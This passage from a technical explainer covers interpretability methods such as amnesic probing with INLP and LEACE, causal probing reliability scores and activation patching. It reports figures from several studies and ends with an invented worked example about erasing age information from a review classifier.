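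A linear removal can also be incomplete. When Elazar and colleagues removed the 12 parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the word visible, probes on the layers above lost only about 6 to 13 points. Those layers had used the information left after the edit to make the property linearly readable again. An unchanged output after such an edit would therefore not show that BERT ignores parts of speech.

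### Damage to other features

BERT's vectors have 768 numbers, so removing hundreds of directions can destroy much more than grammar. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the test with more precise edits. For the three properties in the table, INLP removed 779, 765 and 240 directions, while LEACE removed 41, 45 and 12. Word prediction accuracy was 94.1% before any edit.

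| Property | INLP | Random, as many as INLP | LEACE | Random, as many as LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 kinds | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Part of speech, 12 kinds | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

For the first two properties, removing random directions did more damage than INLP, so the INLP result is no evidence that BERT uses them. With LEACE, removing the property did more damage than the control in all three cases. Mean projection, a simpler method that removes the differences between class means, gave the same pattern. The original conclusion about these properties still held, but the apparent effect of grammatical dependencies fell from 85 points to seven.

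Removing random directions as a control cannot rule out damage to features correlated with the property. If determiners tend to be short words, an edit that erases the part of speech also erases some information about word length. Putting the labels back is meant to detect such damage, but this control is lenient. Elazar and colleagues found that adding labels and retraining raised accuracy by three or four points even when they had removed nothing, so recovery to the original accuracy can hide some unrelated damage.

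Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measure such damage with separate probes. In "the boy with the keys locks the door", the verb is singular because "boy" is. They edited BERT's representation at the verb's position to change the number of the subject. New probes, fitted on other sentences, measured completeness $C$, which is how fully the subject's number had changed, and selectivity $S$, which is how little the number of "keys" had changed. Their overall reliability score is

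$$R = \frac{2CS}{C+S}$$

so an edit that does nothing scores zero despite its perfect selectivity. They fitted these probes on sentences in which the two numbers were statistically independent, because otherwise a probe for one could have relied on the other.

No method was reliable at every layer. Switching between singular and plural was far more reliable than erasing grammatical number. More reliable edits also had larger effects on BERT's answers, which suggests that an unreliable edit can make a property look less important than it is. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that a stronger edit may remove more of the property but also do more damage to other information in the representation. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same scores to newer models such as Llama-3-8B.

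### Swapping information between two inputs

Activation patching replaces a model's hidden state with one from another input, so it does not have to erase anything. Joshi and colleagues describe an example with two landmarks:

1. Give the model "The Eiffel Tower is in" and record its answer, "Paris".

2. Give it "The Colosseum is in" and store the hidden states.

3. Run the first prompt again, but replace the hidden state at one layer and position with the stored one. The rest of the network computes as usual.

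4. Measure how far the output has moved from "Paris" towards "Rome", for instance by the change in $\log P(\text{Rome}) - \log P(\text{Paris})$.

5. As a control, patch in a state from another Paris landmark, which should leave the answer unchanged.

The earlier experiments on post-training used the same operation, but exchanged states between two versions of a model instead of two prompts.

Replacing a whole state also swaps everything else that differs between a French tower and a Roman arena. To test only what a linear probe reads, one can swap the part of the state along the probe's direction. If $u$ is that direction, with length one, the edited state is

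$$h' = h + \big(u^\top h_{\text{new}} - u^\top h\big)\,u$$

which gives the probe the new value and leaves everything at right angles to $u$ as it was.

Joshi and colleagues stress that a successful patch shows that the changed state is enough to change the output on the tested prompts. The model may have other routes to the same answer, which also makes a null result weaker evidence. If the model stores the city in two places and either one is enough, erasing one of them won't change the output.

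Another objection is that an edited state may be unlike any that the model normally computes. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found such states with three common methods, including a patch along a single direction. The unusual state may cause some of the change in behaviour, so the control edit should produce a state about as unusual as the one the real edit produces.

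Both problems are easier to see when researchers replace an entire input representation. Moon and Brenner (2026), in *Does a Prosody-Trained Representation Help Beyond Trainable Fusion?*, used newly trained connecting layers to add a representation of pitch, loudness and similar cues to a frozen speech recogniser. A control system had the same layers but received only zeros during both training and use. After training, they gave the first system altered versions of the representation and measured how many percentage points its word error rate rose.

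| Test recordings | Order shuffled in time | From another recording | All zeros | Unaltered system minus control system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buckeye | +0.17 | +0.42 | +4.85 | +0.07 |
| Switchboard | +0.30 | +1.06 | +16.93 | −0.09 |
| AMI | +0.35 | +1.01 | +12.77 | 0.00 |

The large effect of the zeros is weak evidence of dependence, because the system had never received them in training. A representation from another recording is much more like the system's normal input, and it still made recognition significantly worse on all three collections, so the system did depend on the cues. However, it was no more accurate than the control system, which had never had them. Moon and Brenner suggest that the recogniser may already have contained similar information. Altering the input can therefore test whether a model depends on a cue, but testing whether the cue improves the model requires a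 separately trained control system.

### Does the model use what the probe uses?

A model can depend on age and still not use the features that the probe uses. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for whether a statement is true, in a Gemma model instructed to answer deceptively. They split the hidden states into features with a sparse autoencoder and ranked the features by how closely they lined up with the probe's weights and, separately, by how sensitive the model's True or False answer was to them. Only about 12% of the top features were on both lists.

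Removing features that were on both lists changed 10.5% of the answers, averaged over five runs. Removing the same number of features that only the probe weighted heavily changed 5.9%, and removing random features changed 1.0%. On held-out statements, the first two figures were closer, at 12.2% and 8.5%. The larger effect of the shared features is unsurprising, since Tiwari and colleagues had chosen them partly for their influence on the answer. When they instead chose features by their contribution to the probe's score, which also takes into account how active each feature is, removing them changed 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for features chosen by weights alone. Some of the mismatch therefore came from reading the probe's weights without checking which features were active.

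An intervention can also miss a real dependence. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) gave three models a cue in the prompt that changed their decisions. The cue was recoverable from their hidden states, most easily at layer 3, close to where it entered the network. But none of the study's estimates of how the decision depended on the cue inside the models survived its controls. The cue can affect the decision only through the hidden states, so the estimates must be at fault. The study recommends adding a control edit based on scrambled identities, because a control that matches the real edit only geometrically may be too weak.

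*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies models that control robots, adds a useful test to run before intervening on the hidden states. The test changes the inputs that a property depends on and checks whether the original probe, without refitting, still predicts the property. A probe that relied on an accidental correlation in its training data will often fail. The study calls passing this test "strong decodability" and still requires a separate test of whether the model uses the signal.

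### An invented case

In an invented example, a network sorts customer reviews into positive and negative, and its designers use an adversary head to remove the reviewer's age group. Half of the reviewers are over 35. On 10,000 held-out reviews, the adversary head identifies the age group correctly 50% of the time, while a new linear probe does so 80% of the time. The same probe scores 72% on an untrained encoder. Erasing age from the representation with LEACE doesn't change the network's accuracy at sorting the reviews.

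The representation certainly contains information about age. For two equally common groups, an accuracy of 80% means that the mutual information between the representation and the age group is at least $1 - H(0.2) = 0.28$ bits, where $H(0.2)$ is the entropy of an event with probability 0.2. The accuracy also supports the claim that a simple reader can extract age, provided that "simple" means linear and the reader has labelled examples to learn from.

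The adversary head's answers are 50% accurate, so they don't support the claim that it reads age. A head that always gives the same answer would be 50% accurate too, even if its scores ranked older authors above younger ones, so the designers should also check its AUROC.

The four results do not support the claim that the network's decisions depend on age, but they leave out details needed to tell whether the claim is false. LEACE removes only what linear classifiers can read, and a main classifier with a hidden layer could use what remains, so the designers should fit a nonlinear probe after the erasure. They should also compare individual decisions, since accuracy can stay the same while different reviews get the wrong label. To confirm that their test can detect an effect, they should erase something that the classifier must use, such as whether the review is positive. If the nonlinear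 probe cannot recover age, erasing age leaves individual decisions unchanged, and erasing whether the review is positive changes them, the designers can say that the decisions do not depend on age at this layer, for reviews like these.

The probe scores 30 points above chance on the trained encoder and 22 points above chance on the untrained one, so most of the age information was present before training. If the eight-point difference holds up across several random seeds, it supports the weaker claim that training made age somewhat easier to read.

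The untrained encoder's 72% doesn't show whether the adversary removed anything, because that encoder was trained with neither the adversary nor the main task. To find out, the designers need to train the same network without the adversary and probe it the same way. If that probe scores 90%, the adversary made age harder for a linear classifier to read, though far from unreadable. If it also scores 80%, the adversary made no measurable difference.
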